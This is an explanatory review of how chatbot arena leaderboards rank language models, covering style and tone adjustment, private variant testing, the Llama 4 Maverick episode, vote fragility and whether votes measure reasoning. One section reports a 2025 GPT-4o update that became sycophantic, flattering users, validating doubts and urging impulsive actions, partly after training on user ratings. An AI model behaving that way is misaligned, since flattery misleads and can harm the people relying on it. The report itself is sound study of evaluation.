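HUMAINE also asked people to compare models on separate qualities, and they found some qualities much harder to judge than others. Ties made up 10% of the overall judgments but 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. This may be because ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to think about a model's safety, or because the models behaved equally well. Either way, a vote after a casual chat is much better evidence of which model someone liked than of which one is safer. The study covered short, written conversations in two countries, so it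 can't show how preferences differ elsewhere.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate ranking to each language and language family, using about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. These rankings predicted votes in their own language or family far better than the general ranking did. Grok 4 was among the top five models overall but came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

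Language probably matters, since a model may write better in one language than in another. But the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to calculate it, and included groups with as few as 50 votes. A ranking that scores 52 models can fit 50 votes very closely even if the votes are random. A fair test would check how well each ranking predicts votes that were not used to calculate it.

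Moondra and colleagues also argue that the general ranking hides conflict because most votes cancel out, with a vote for A over B offsetting one for B over A. But closely matched models would produce the same pattern even if voters weren't split into groups with opposing preferences. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the 40 votes for B cancel 40 for A, so 80% of the votes cancel.

### Choosing a different mix

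One response to these differences is to stop looking for a single winner. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) treats ranking as a problem of fair representation and considers a user who tries the top three models to find one they like. Suppose 60% of people want brief answers and 40% want chatty ones. A ranking by average preference could fill all three places with models that give brief answers, leaving the other 40% without a model they like. A better top three would include at least one chatty model, even if its average score were lower.

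Another response is to let people decide which questions matter. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. All eight preferred arenas to static benchmarks, though five had barely heard of either kind of leaderboard before. All eight also distrusted the rankings and treated them as a rough way to narrow the choice. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. Five wanted separate scores for different tasks, and four wanted to know who the voters were. Because the study had only eight participants, mostly doctoral students, the reasons they gave are more useful than the numbers.

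Jung and colleagues found that, compared with the overall ranking, the order of the models in the 2025 data changed little in some subjects and a great deal in others. They then built a leaderboard with separate scores for each subject. The rankings for home maintenance and applied engineering had correlations of more than 0.93 with the overall ranking. The correlation was 0.70 for building the visible part of websites and 0.60 for processing and analysing data. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

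A user of the tool starts with a tree of topics, chooses the ones that matter to them and can give some of these double weight. The ranking updates immediately. Clicking on a score shows the prompts and answers it is based on, so the user can see why a model won and whether a topic contains the kind of questions they expected.

Ten people tried the tool in 45-minute sessions, each choosing a model for a particular job. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro ranked higher on the topics they selected. Another saw a 100% win rate in mathematics education for a model from Moonshot's Kimi series and ignored it because it came from too few battles. The more closely a selection matches someone's needs, the fewer votes it contains and the less certain the ranking becomes. The sessions showed that people could use the tool sensibly, but did not test whether they ended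 up with better models.

Jung and colleagues warn that people may also choose topics too narrowly or let their organisation's biases shape the choice. Changing the topics' weights doesn't change who votes. A company building a tutor for teenagers can leave out programming and count school science twice, but the science votes still come from visitors to Chatbot Arena, few of whom may be teenagers or teachers.

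## How much do length, formatting and tone move votes?

People vote on whole answers, so length, layout and tone count as well as content. For example, two models may give the same advice about a leaking tap, but one writes a plain paragraph while the other opens cheerfully and lists numbered steps with the tools in bold. Longer, more heavily formatted and more cheerful answers tend to win, and several arenas now adjust their rankings for some of these effects. It is much less clear whether the adjusted rankings are better.

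### How style control works

By the summer of 2024, parts of Chatbot Arena's ranking looked odd. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. They suspected style, and LMSYS (2024) published their method for adjusting the scores, called style control, on 28 August. It adds one term, s, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

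P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a − s))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. The new term is the advantage that A's answer gets from its style, and it has four parts:

s = g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length in tokens, headings, bold passages or lists. Each g is a coefficient that measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A computer estimates the coefficients and the strengths together from the recorded votes.

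Li and colleagues measure a difference in length relative to the total length of the two answers:

z = (A's tokens − B's tokens) / (A's tokens + B's tokens)

A 20-token difference gives a z of only 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, and few readers would notice it. When the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, z is 0.33, because one answer is twice as long as the other. The calculation then rescales all four features so that 1 means one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers.

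Suppose models A and B meet in 200 battles. A's answer is longer in 150 of them, always by the same proportion, and A wins 90 of those (60%). In the other 50, B's answer is longer by that proportion, and A wins 20 (40%). A wins 110 of the 200 votes overall, so the ordinary formula puts it 35 points ahead. But the longer answer won 60% of the time whichever model wrote it. With style control, the best fit therefore gives the two models equal scores, because length accounts for all of A's lead.

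The adjusted scores therefore predict how models would do against each other if their answers had the same length and formatting. Each style coefficient measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning when two models are equally strong. In the 2024 votes, the coefficient for length was 0.249. An answer that was one standard deviation longer had about 28% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 56–44 one. That is equivalent to about 43 rating points, while lists, headings and bold text each corresponded to only three to five.

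The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models in the 2024 ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B. On harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o.

Style control was optional at first. It has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so visitors see adjusted scores unless they switch it off. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style coefficients for written conversation as fairly stable over time. In August 2025, however, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently for answers based on web searches, and it went back to unadjusted scores on its search leaderboard while it studied why.

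### Tone and emoji

Arena later extended the method to tone, because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. It counted the emoji in each answer and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into five classes, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) to very positive (excited and highly encouraging). When the formula included these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose.

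Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them and like it when it does.

A 64% win rate is equivalent to a lead of about 100 points, but these simple win rates don't adjust for each model's strength. A cheerful tone would also appear to help if the stronger models happened to be the cheerful ones. The fitted formula is better evidence because it does adjust for strength, and in it a positive tone was still strongly associated with winning, even when Arena left out the formatting features. Arena cautioned that an answer's tone and quality might still be linked for other reasons.

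### What wins votes in French

A more detailed study comes from the French arena, compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes (those that picked a winner) on French conversations and ranked 116 models. They used only the text on screen when the user voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. Besides formatting and length, they measured each answer's readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

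The share of different words in a text falls as the text gets longer, because words recur. To compare vocabulary across answers of different lengths, the researchers moved a 50-word window along each answer and averaged the share of different words inside it. An answer with 40 different words in every 50 would score 0.8, whatever its length.

The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer, after adjusting for model strength. The last column comes from the 127,092 battles for which the researchers had every measurement.

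| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The estimate for a feature depends heavily on what else is in the formula. Lists look important on their own, but answers with many lists also tend to be long and full of bold text. Once the formula includes everything else, the association for lists is too small to distinguish from chance. The associations for bold text and varied vocabulary held up best across versions of the analysis, and in the last column they are about 18 and 27 points, respectively.

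Varied vocabulary had almost no correlation with length, so it does not simply reflect longer answers. It may partly reflect more specific answers, which use more names and technical terms. When the researchers ignored capitalised words, a rough way of removing names, the figure fell from 16.8% to 13.3%.

The link between formatting and votes also varied with the length of the conversation and the type of request. After adjusting for other formatting features, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds when they voted after several. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text may help readers find the main points when they have little else to judge by. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, so longer conversations may differ in other ways. Code blocks were associated with higher odds of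 winning on programming requests (+13.1%) and lower odds on writing requests (−6.1%). These opposite results could explain why code blocks seemed to make so little difference overall, although the keyword rules used to sort the requests were crude.

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, while its open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48. Two Mistral models that also use a lot of formatting fell 35 and 33 places. Many of the models had similar scores, so a small change in score could move a model many places. The adjusted and unadjusted scores had a correlation of 0.93. Adjusting for formatting alone changed the predicted winner in only 5.3% of the battles.

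### Do other voters respond in the same way?

Huang and colleagues measured style coefficients again in October 2026, in an arena of their own. They had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same unfinished NVIDIA model. Visitors to a website, some of them at a conference on language models, then compared the chatbots without knowing which was which. The researchers included NVIDIA's own finished version for comparison. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its chatbot, trained it further and submitted it to a new round of voting.

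The scale is the same as Chatbot Arena's, so the two sets of coefficients are comparable. The table converts them into points of Arena score per standard deviation of each feature, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | First stage | Second stage | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) | 43 |
| Lists | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) | 5 |
| Headings | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) | 4 |
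| Bold text | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) | 3 |

The intervals are wide because the estimates come from only 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second. Both intervals for length include Chatbot Arena's figure. The clearest difference is in the effect of lists, which was at least seven times as large as on Chatbot Arena in both stages, and both intervals lie entirely above 5 points. Bold text seemed to affect votes only in the first stage.

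The French study scales its features differently, so its figures are not directly comparable with these. But it found that bold text had the strongest effect of any formatting feature, and that lists hardly mattered once the formula included length and language. The effect of a bulleted list on votes evidently varies between arenas, so an arena that borrowed another site's coefficients could easily correct too much or too little.

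In simple counts from the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. NVIDIA's chatbot led the best of the agents' chatbots by 1182 points to 1161 without style control, but with it the two were nearly level, at 1094 and 1095.

### Bias, or part of a good answer?

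None of these studies changed an answer's style while keeping its content the same, so they can't show that style itself won the votes. People may choose long answers because they like length, or because short answers leave things out. Li and colleagues raised this problem. Explaining the steps on a reasoning question makes an answer longer, and may also make it better.

Suppose the longer answers in the 200-vote example won because they showed the working, while the shorter ones gave only a result. A shows its working more often than B, so its 35-point lead reflects a real advantage, and style control has removed that lead.

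The French votes fit this account to some extent. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones, as one would expect if very short answers are incomplete and very long ones are padded. Part of that contrast may come from how the French study measured length. It used the raw difference in tokens, and 200 extra tokens can double a short answer but add proportionally little to a long one.

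Length is hard to separate from quality, as one chatbot in Huang and colleagues' study shows. In the first stage, its median answer was 61 tokens, or about 45 words, and it came last. After further training, its median answer was 508 tokens, and its style-controlled score went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 behind. If style control had completely removed the effect of length, longer answers alone could not have narrowed the gap. The new answers may have been more complete, or the training may have improved them in other ways. The formula, which has a single coefficient for length, may also have corrected too little for extremely short answers. Another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

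What counts as style is also debatable. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that adjusts for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. Slower answers tended to win, and Scale AI suggested that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason before replying are slower, and on difficult prompts users preferred the reasoning versions of Claude to the faster ones. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, which may have penalised it for useful reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first before any adjustment and fourth after all three.

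Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether style control made the French ranking agree better with seven tests that use no votes, as one might expect if style control removed mostly bias. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions. The figures below are correlations between each test and the French ranking.

| Test | Models compared | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for length and language too |
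|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven tests. Each drop could be due to chance, and four of the tests covered 13 models or fewer. Together, the drops are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tests measure related abilities and can include the same models. The study therefore gives no sign that adjustment brings the ranking closer to ability, but it does not show that the unadjusted ranking is better. Many of the tests concern science, mathematics or programming, so a ranking based on everyday French conversations could be useful without matching them.

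The comparison with the Epoch index also left out some of the models that style control affects most, including GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508. On compar:IA's live site on 27 July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable.

An experiment could settle much of this by showing some people an answer with formatting and others the same answer without it. Li and colleagues hoped in 2024 to run randomised trials of this kind. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending them, and advised arenas to publish adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side in the meantime. That seems sensible, because the rankings have different uses. Someone who will read a chatbot's answers as they come has good reason to use the unadjusted ranking. A company that plans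 to set the length and layout of the answers may learn more from the adjusted one, although a model that writes well at length may not write well in brief.

### When approval rewards flattery

People may also reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

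OpenAI had changed several things at once, including training the model partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's answers. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

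The signal here was feedback from ChatGPT's own users, not arena votes, and OpenAI could not say how much of the problem that feedback had caused. But an arena vote is also a quick judgment by the person who asked the question, who may enjoy hearing that they are right. Style control does little about that, because a model can endorse a terrible business plan in one short, calm, unformatted paragraph. Arena's tone labels would probably count that answer as neutral, because Arena instructs its labelling model to judge how the chatbot expresses itself and to ignore the user's messages.

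## Can a model reach the top without being better?

A model can climb Chatbot Arena's ranking without becoming more capable. Its developer can test many versions and publish only the one that happens to score highest, or tune a model to voters' tastes. Luck usually adds only a few points, but that can be enough to change the order of the leading models, which are often that close together.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed case against the platform in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, and concluded that the platform's practices favoured a few large companies. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the team began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. The platform also has a commercial interest, because it sells evaluations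 to some of the companies it ranks.

### Testing versions in private

Developers can enter unreleased models in Chatbot Arena under made-up names. Visitors vote on them in ordinary battles, and the developer receives the scores. The policy LMSYS published in March 2024 allowed only publicly available models onto the leaderboard. This stopped companies from advertising models that nobody could use, but it also kept the scores of abandoned versions private. A company with ten candidates could test them all and release the highest scorer without revealing the other nine scores.

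To find out how often this happened, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The counts are approximate because a model's answer about its maker is sometimes wrong. Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests in the platform's first two years, alongside more than 400 public models.

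LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied any secret or preferential treatment. LMArena said that its policy had been public for over a year and that any developer could test as many variants as the system could handle. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow developers to test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear and that smaller developers may not have known they had the option.

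### What luck is worth

Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model. Their true scores are the same, but some copies happen to get kinder voters or easier prompts. If the resulting errors in their scores follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring copy will average about 1.54 standard deviations above their true score.

On the November 2026 leaderboard, a model with about 4,300 votes had an interval of plus or minus 10 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation would be about 6.

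| Identical copies tested | Expected lead of the best over its true score | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

LMArena's own analysis found a similar effect of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. An extra 9 points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50% to 51.3%, but that is more than the 7 points by which Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard in November 2026.

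Singh and colleagues reported much larger effects from a simulation. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the paper, objected that the 100-point result depended entirely on how much the researchers let the simulated scores vary.

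The Cohere team also tried it on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the platform they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, since each interval extended about 20 points either way, but a company can still gain an advantage from noise if it can choose which score to publish.

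The team then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably preferred one variant to the other.

When variants differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score rewards both quality and luck. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck in the voting adds an error with a standard deviation of 6. The winner will then score about 18 points above the average variant, with about 13 of those points due to quality and 5 due to luck.

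LMArena pointed out that new votes gradually remove the luck. If the 5 lucky points came from 3,000 test votes, another 3,000 votes after release would cut them to about 2.5, and 27,000 would cut them to 0.5. The other 13 points would remain. LMArena considers this remaining gain a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But it shows only that voters preferred that variant, perhaps because it was more cheerful or used more lists.

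In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, made the simpler request that the leaderboard show how many variants a company had tested and how each had scored. Readers could then see whether a whole family of models had done well or a single version had stood out from 20 weaker ones.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

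Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how tuning a model for voters could affect its ranking. A version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental came second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. When they tried the public version, they noticed that it did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen in the battles.

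In a public statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, the platform said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The platform released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and added the public version of Maverick to the arena.

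The votes for the experimental version may well have been sincere, but people could learn little from its rank about the model they could download. It is also unclear how much Meta gained by testing 27 variants, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the variants' scores.

### Learning from the arena's prompts

Private testing also shows developers what people ask. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends it. Developers whose models ran on another company's computers could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Cohere's share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

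Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the platform's data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, whose finished versions anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones. LMArena objected that the paper put the open models' share at 8.8% when it was 40.9%. But the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about which models count as open.

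The site also showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. Extra battles make a score more precise without directly raising it, but they also give the developer more data for training.

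To see how much such data might help, the Cohere team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each version got the same amount of training, but with a different share of data from Chatbot Arena battles. The team then used GPT-4o to judge each version against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. It also gave all three versions MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

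| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reported a 112% relative gain in win rate. LMArena replied that the experiment could not show a gain of that size on Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard uses a language model as judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had noted that Arena-Hard's ranking has a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's, but a test can put many models in the right order and still exaggerate how much one model gains from a particular kind of training.

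The researchers took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the improvement was narrow. However, multiple-choice questions reveal little about whether a model has improved at conversation. The experiment shows that training on Chatbot Arena data can help a great deal with similar prompts, but it doesn't show whether the model became more useful elsewhere. Also, 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

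### Models that quietly disappeared

By April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the platform officially listed only 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues called the 205 "silently deprecated" because the platform had not told their developers. Removal affected 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

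A retired model's rating is still based on its old votes, but the mix of prompts changes. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was unusually good at Russian but retired early, its rating would barely reflect that strength.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The battles shifted from mostly the first task to mostly the second. Removing D halfway through changed the final order of the other models. The researchers chose extreme reversals in strength, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted the real one.

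### What the platform changed

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the rules in Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena shares the scores of unreleased models privately, and developers can withdraw them |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several, as far as capacity allows |
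| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can appear more often |
| List every model removed | A public list records models retired from battles |

Arena has adopted the last recommendation but not the first two, which matter most for selection. Instead, it has added warning labels. Under the policy of May 2025, LMArena (2025) would mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that had first competed anonymously, regardless of how many variants its developer had tried, but readers still can't see that number.

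The rules now also address the problem with Maverick. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena will remove the model if the two differ.

LMArena said in May 2025 that it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, but in its 2026 policy Arena says only that it periodically shares portions of its data. Outsiders need such data to look for dishonest voting, which could also push a model up the ranking.

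### Two votes out of 57,477

Even when votes are honest, first place can depend on very few of them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. This method can miss a small set of decisive votes, but the recalculation confirms any set it finds.

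Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In those two votes, it had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes swapped the models in fifth and sixth place.

An unexpected loss lowers a model's score more than an expected one, but the effect is still small. For a model with 5,000 battles, mostly against opponents of equal strength, deleting a loss that had a 5% chance of happening raises the score by about 0.13 points. Deleting two such votes can therefore change the leader only when the top two models are practically tied.

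Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other contests:

| Contest | Results removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, with human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

They suggested that MT-Bench was sturdier because it used expert judges and carefully chosen questions. But MT-Bench also compared only six models, so its top two may have been further apart. The basketball figure shows that a close race alone can make first place fragile, even when the results don't depend on anyone's opinion.

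A ranking can be stable overall even if its first place is fragile. Swapping two versions of GPT-4 hardly matters to someone choosing between GPT-4 and the model in 43rd place. Huang and colleagues did not test whether removing a few votes would move many models a long way, which would make the whole ranking fragile. They checked whether any model dropped out of the top one, three, five, ten or twenty, so a swap between two neighbours counted as a change. They also used hindsight to pick the most damaging votes to remove, and two random deletions would be very unlikely to have the same effect.

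### How many votes settle a close race?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many votes it takes to tell two models apart. If the stronger one wins a share p of the battles between them, leaving out ties, the number needed is roughly:

n = 2.63 / (p − 0.5)²

With that many votes, a standard statistical test would detect the difference 90% of the time and would wrongly report a difference between two equal models 5% of the time. Halving the margin over 50% quadruples the number of votes needed. The table applies the formula to gaps in Arena score.

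| Gap in Arena score | Stronger model's win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 1,270,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 26,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 42 | 56% | 730 |
| 100 | 64% | 130 |
| 265 | 82% | 26 |

The last row matches the typical pair in Lee's data, which covered 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. Most pairs were easy to separate, but in six (17.6%) the stronger model won no more than 60% of the time, and the typical pair among those six needed about 500 votes. Lee argues that a small study that finds no clear winner may have collected too few votes to find one, so its result doesn't show that the models are equally good.

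Lee also argues that carefully chosen questions, such as MT-Bench's, make models easier to separate because preferences vary less from one question to the next. The paper's figures give this only mixed support. In the typical MT-Bench pair, the stronger model won 79% of the time, compared with 82% on Chatbot Arena, and near-ties were about as common on both. However, the two sets contained different pairs of models, so the figures are not directly comparable.

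The Bradley-Terry model also uses battles against other opponents, but this indirect evidence is weaker. If two models never met and faced only equal opponents, each would need about twice as many votes as the table shows. For Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026, each would have needed about 52,000 votes, far more than either had.

Detecting the 39-point gap between Carbon and Kimi K3, which is in 22nd place, would take about 840 direct votes, compared with 26,000 for the gap between first and second.

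## Why does a vote say so little about reasoning?

With enough votes, an arena can establish which of two models people prefer, but the preferred model may still be the worse reasoner. Users choose the prompts, so nobody controls which skill each comparison tests. Each vote reflects everything people like in an answer, not only its reasoning. Voters often can't check the answer to a hard question, and they judge only the answer, not the steps behind it.

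### How a weak reasoner can lead

Suppose model P writes friendly, readable prose but reasons badly, and model Q does the opposite. Nine prompts in ten need little reasoning, and P wins 55% of those battles. It wins only 20% of the rest. Its overall win rate is:

0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 20% = 51.5%

P therefore ranks about 10 points above Q, although it loses four in five of the battles that need reasoning. The outcome depends on what users happen to ask:

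| Share of prompts that need reasoning | P's overall win rate | P's lead in Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 35 |
| 10% | 51.5% | 10 |
| 20% | 48% | −14 |
| 50% | 37.5% | −89 |
| 100% | 20% | −241 |

Q overtakes P once more than one prompt in seven needs reasoning, even if neither model has changed.

The 10% is invented, but demanding prompts seem to be a minority. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) ran 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, through BenchBuilder, their program for selecting demanding prompts. It kept a little over 4,500, or about 3%. BenchBuilder is strict, so the share that needs at least some reasoning is probably larger.

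Even on a reasoning prompt, people can vote for an answer for reasons other than the quality of its reasoning. Someone deciding whether to fix their mortgage rate might get a correct calculation from model Q and a wrong one from model P, but vote for P because it explained the jargon. The site records this vote the same way it would if P had done the better calculation.

A vote also doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Suppose a traveller asks two models when to leave for the airport. One gets seven of eight steps right but misreads a 50-minute transfer as 15 minutes, and the other guesses. Both give a bad departure time, so the traveller votes that both are bad. If the guess had happened to be right, the traveller would have voted for the model that guessed.

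### Do voters notice mistakes?

An early experiment suggested that people often miss factual errors, even glaring ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions contained factual errors and others contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. Half were about 100 words long and half about 50. The researchers edited answers that didn't follow the instructions by hand. Then 377 American crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table shows Elo ratings for five of the versions.

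| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Factually correct with bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd's ratings imply that the correct long answer would beat the one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% under the experts' ratings. The crowd even rated the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one. The errors were obvious. In an example about dealing with stress, the flawed answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of playing the flute and yoga.

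The crowd workers judged answers to questions they had not asked, and may have cared less about those answers than Chatbot Arena users do. The expert ratings are also rough, because each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons. The questions needed no special knowledge, so the study tests how well people check facts more than how well they check arguments. But people who do not question a claim like the one about ten cups of coffee are also unlikely to find a flaw in a proof.

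Wu and Aji also asked people and GPT-4 to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which should have kept a pleasant style from hiding factual errors. GPT-4's judgments of accuracy became considerably better, but the crowd's did not improve significantly, since separate questions help little if people do not check the facts.

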